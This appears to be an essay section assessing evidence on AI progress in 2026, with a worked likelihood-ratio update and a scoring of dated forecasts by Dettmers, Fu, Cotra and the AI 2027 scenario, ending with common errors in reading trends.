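Other evidence overlaps less. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back the work where AI would help most, as developers did in its earlier trial. Still, the experiment covered a single task with an easily measured goal,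 and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet automate Epoch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a test that included newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. That is good evidence about the level models have reached but poor evidence about how fast they are improving, because the number of passes stays at zero until a model meets the standard.

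### A worked update

Suppose we want to know whether AI progress in general, including on work that software can't grade, was at least as fast in 2026 as in 2025. The *likelihood ratio* for a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence gives the new odds. A result that is equally likely either way, such as the saturation of an old benchmark, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

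Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174. The trend for reasoning models before Astra would have reached about 168 by then, so the model was roughly five months ahead. They also found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

These ratios are assumptions, and readers should replace them with their own:

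| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| ECI record above its earlier trend | 4 |
| Time horizon still growing exponentially | 3 |
| Estimated speed-up at Anthropic | 3 |
| METR's randomised pilot | 1.5 |
| New computing capacity growing 2.5x a year | 1.5 |
| Poor reliability on real assignments | 0.7 |

Starting from even odds and treating all six as independent, the odds become 57 to 1, a probability of 98%. But the top three belong in one group. If they are equally precise and their errors follow a normal distribution, the group's ratio is

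$$\log LR_{\text{group}} = \frac{\log LR_1 + \log LR_2 + \log LR_3}{1+2\rho}$$

| Correlation within the group | Group's likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 36 | 57 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 (the same evidence three times) | 3.3 | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of being wrong is eight times what it is when all six are treated as independent. A reader who thinks checkable tasks reveal little about other work might give the whole group a ratio of 2, which leaves 76%. The ratios also apply only to this question. Most would be closer to 1 if the question were whether progress will sustain itself without more people or chips.

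### Dettmers and Fu a year later

Dated forecasts help test the interpretations behind them. In December 2025, Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years. The one-year forecast comes due on 10 December 2026 and looks wrong, because new computing capacity was still growing fast in November and OpenAI's pretraining had improved more quickly in 2026 than in the years before. He also wrote that scaling in 2026 and 2027 "better work out better" than in 2025, and so far it has. His suggestion that Gemini might mark a plateau has held up worst, because the ECI record has risen by about 20 points since Gemini 3 Pro.

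The two-year version and his prediction that gains from whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027 aren't due until December 2027. His claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully can't be scored by cost until there is a reliable price for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation.

Part of his argument may still be right. New capacity is growing 2.5x a year, half the fivefold growth estimated for total computing since 2022, so compute growth may already have slowed while other gains made up the difference. He also thought small developers such as Moonshot AI might build the best model. None of them leads the ECI, and Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

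Fu had argued that no released model had yet come from a cluster of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. According to The Next Web (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, linked Astra's training to a "100K+" cluster of Grace Blackwell chips. His wording could also mean 100,000 racks, but at 72 GPUs a rack that would be 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any known training cluster. Huang also has a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells the chips, and he said 400,000 more were coming.

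The hardware Fu was waiting for has now been used to build a model, which scored 1.7 points above Epoch's trend line. This supports his point about delay but doesn't show a leap, and staying on the trend line may require bigger clusters. According to Together AI's summary, Fu also expects another order of magnitude from designing software and hardware together. That prediction has no date, so it can't be shown wrong by any particular time.

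In a joint interview in January, the MAD Podcast listed more varied hardware, small specialised models and designs beyond the transformer as things to watch in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power Broadcom shipped in Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter, which is some evidence for the change in hardware.

### Cotra's numbers for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra published forecasts on 14 January 2026 with a due date of 31 December, so none is final.

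| Quantity | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI score | 169 | – | 174 in November |
| Longest 50% time horizon METR reports | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours in May |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | Anthropic alone at $68 billion in the third quarter |

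She started her ECI forecast from a record of 154 and assumed growth would stay close to the existing 15.5 points a year. The forecast was 5 points too low, or about four months of progress, though revisions to the index may account for some of that. Her revenue forecast looks low too, because the other two companies need only $42 billion combined to reach her median, and OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year in the spring.

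Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast within two months. The growth rate since 2019 had implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she had raised that to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. Then in February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that agents would probably reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. METR's newer suite has longer tasks, but its mix of tasks is different, so a result from it won't clearly show whether either forecast was right.

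Cotra also listed things AI probably still couldn't do by December, and expected to be right about four in five of them. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result may not meet Cotra's exact wording, because a human shared the credit, but it suggests she set the limit too low.

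Another item on her list was matching top players at the video game *Slay the Spire 2*. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the original game to winning over 90% of runs. Those runs were at base difficulty, and winning them is far from matching a top player, so this forecast remains open. Cotra also put the chance of near-full automation of AI research by December at 10%. METR found in October that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, which makes near-full automation by December very unlikely.

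### AI 2027 and expert panels

The *AI 2027* scenario looks too slow on one indicator and too fast on another. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But by Naam's count, the scenario's 80% time horizon is 111 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal work. Most of that gap is between benchmarks and internal work, since the scenario's horizon is only about 3.4 times as long as benchmark scores suggest. The scenario's most dramatic events are set in 2027, so nobody can check them yet.

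Expert panels have tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, said in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. But for 2025, Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark on her list, though she underestimated the leading companies' yearly revenue, predicting about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion.

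### What the better forecasters relied on

Cotra came close on the ECI by extending a measured trend, and her largest early miss came when she trusted the long-run trend in time horizons more than the recent one. Daniel Kokotajlo had forecast the years up to 2026 before he led *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he had been looking at Cotra's work when he made his revenue prediction for 2023. He also recalls describing "bureaucracies" of AI systems, which are close to today's agent harnesses. Fu relied on the delay between installing chips and releasing models. All three started from measurements or from how the industry works, while Dettmers argued from a physical limit and dated it without showing a calculation.

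That comparison favours people who extend trends, because the main trends didn't break in 2026. In any year without a break, they will do better than someone who predicted one, but they will all be wrong together in the year a break comes. Their successes also aren't independent, because Kokotajlo used Cotra's work, and Cotra, who now works at METR, used data from METR and Epoch AI.

### Common reading errors

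Choosing the start date after seeing the data can bias an estimate of the rate of progress. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the ECI record rose by at least 19 points a year. Measured from Astra instead, it rose by at least 37 points a year, but over at most 69 days. A start date needs a reason independent of the curve's shape, such as the release of the first reasoning models. A careful reader also checks whether other reasonable dates change the answer.

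**Switching indicators.** A sceptic could cite benchmarks while they are flat, then switch to company profits once benchmarks rise, and an enthusiast could do the reverse. Joining results from different tests into one line is the same mistake. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who could have projected speech-recognition scores to 2015, but could not have used them to foresee that reading-comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

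**Treating one release as a trend.** Many people took METR's noisy 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 as a sign of acceleration. Cotra reacted to the same release, but she also looked at the results behind the estimate. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, those counts gave her a better reason to revise her forecast than the 12-hour figure alone.

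**A saturated test can look like a slowdown.** Models that win over 90% of their *Slay the Spire* runs have little room to improve at base difficulty, so their win rate will soon look flat. Only a harder setting would show whether they are still improving.
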